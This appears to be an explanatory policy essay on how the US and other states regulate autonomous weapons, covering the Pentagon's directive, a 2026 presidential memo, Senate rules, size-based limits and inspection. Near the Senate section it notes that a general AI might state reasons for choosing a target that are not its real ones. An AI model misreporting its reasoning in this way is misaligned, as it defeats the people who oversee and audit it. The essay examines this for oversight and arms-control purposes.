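American policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Hegseth, it also requires the weapons to stay within a geographic area, allow people to terminate their use, and resist enemy manipulation (Gallego (2026)).

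The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says it keeps a human in the loop. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that human judgment could mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. By that standard, an officer who chose the area, time and type of target could release thousands of machines with one decision.

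Other governments use different wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many machines one person may supervise.

The directive divides weapons into semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected; autonomous weapons; and autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) explains that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Their hardware and software could do more, so a change of orders could move them into another category.

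The Department of Defense excluded unarmed platforms, mines and systems that are not weapons from its directive. A swarm's unarmed scouts fall outside it, even if their reports determine what the armed drones attack. A general AI that only sends orders might also fall outside it. Lawyers could argue that such an AI is part of the weapon system it directs, but this is unsettled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system itself, which would close much of this gap.

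### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No updated text was public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or decided not to publish the new version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to a directing AI more clearly than the directive does. It requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This prevents a supplier from disabling the AI during a battle, but a developer who discovered a dangerous fault couldn't switch it off either, so the military would need its own way to do that.

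Gallego worried that a rushed update would weaken testing. He also warned that an enemy might trick American weapons into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel US forces.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, but it warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This need not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems.

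Enforcement of existing policy is weak. Government auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

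### The Senate's stalled rules

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific requirements in the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists them. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

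These rules would suit a swarm of ordinary drones fairly well. The Penn and Michigan microrobot could not meet them, because it has almost no memory for records and cannot report from a distance. A general AI could easily write down its reasons for choosing a target, but an investigator could not assume that the stated reasons were the real ones.

The Senate has not passed the bill. A vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes, and the House passed its own version eight days later. In November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027. Early in December, the final text was expected within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which does not mention the autonomous-weapon rules. If the bill fails,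 Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind those rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Limits based on size

In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed limits that would apply directly to very small weapons. He recommended banning, with few exceptions, mobile robots below a size limit of somewhere between 20 and 50 centimetres. He also proposed a ban on very small self-contained sensors, a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to soldiers' bodies without a medical purpose, and inspections to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

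States have adopted none of these proposals as international law. A minimum size is useful because an inspector can check it with a ruler, without seeing any software, and because it applies whether a person or a general AI gives the orders. But armies have since bought many small drones. The 25.5-centimetre Black Hornet would be legal under a 20-centimetre minimum but illegal under a 50-centimetre one without an exception.

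Only voluntary guidelines cover self-replicating machines, and nobody inspects laboratories for compliance. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, advises in its guidelines that developers should not build replicators able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

### What inspectors could check

The two older conventions show how much inspection matters. By July 2023, international inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The biological convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

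Autonomy is hard to inspect because it is mostly software. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then install a different program after they leave. Hardware sometimes provides evidence. In July 2026 an AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that it apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. A missing antenna is good evidence of autonomy, but the presence of one would not show that anyone had used it.

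In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann suggested a way to check after an attack whether a human had been in control. The army would keep a sealed record of the operator's decision and the information behind it. A computer would generate a short code from the record, and the army would give only that code to an international body. An altered record would produce a different code, so if a dispute arose, inspectors could ask for the record and check whether it still matched the original code.

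This would protect military secrets and make the evidence hard to alter. But it would not show whether the operator had thought about the decision or merely pressed a button, and an army could leave some attacks unrecorded. One record could also cover the release of a whole swarm, unless the treaty required a separate decision for each target.

Factories and stockpiles are easier to inspect if the machines are large. Ten thousand 10-inch drones would fill several shipping containers, and inspectors could count them, but they couldn't tell from the number alone whether the drones could work as a swarm. The same factories may also make civilian drones. Stockpiles of microrobots would be far easier to hide, since a million of the Penn and Michigan robots take up about 3.6 cubic centimetres, less than a teaspoon. The factories that make their chips are large and few, but inspectors would have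 to pick out the robots from ordinary electronics.

Inspectors could use buildings and power use to find the large data centres that train general AI models. But running a trained model takes far fewer computers, and from the outside, a server directing a swarm looks much like one answering customers' questions.
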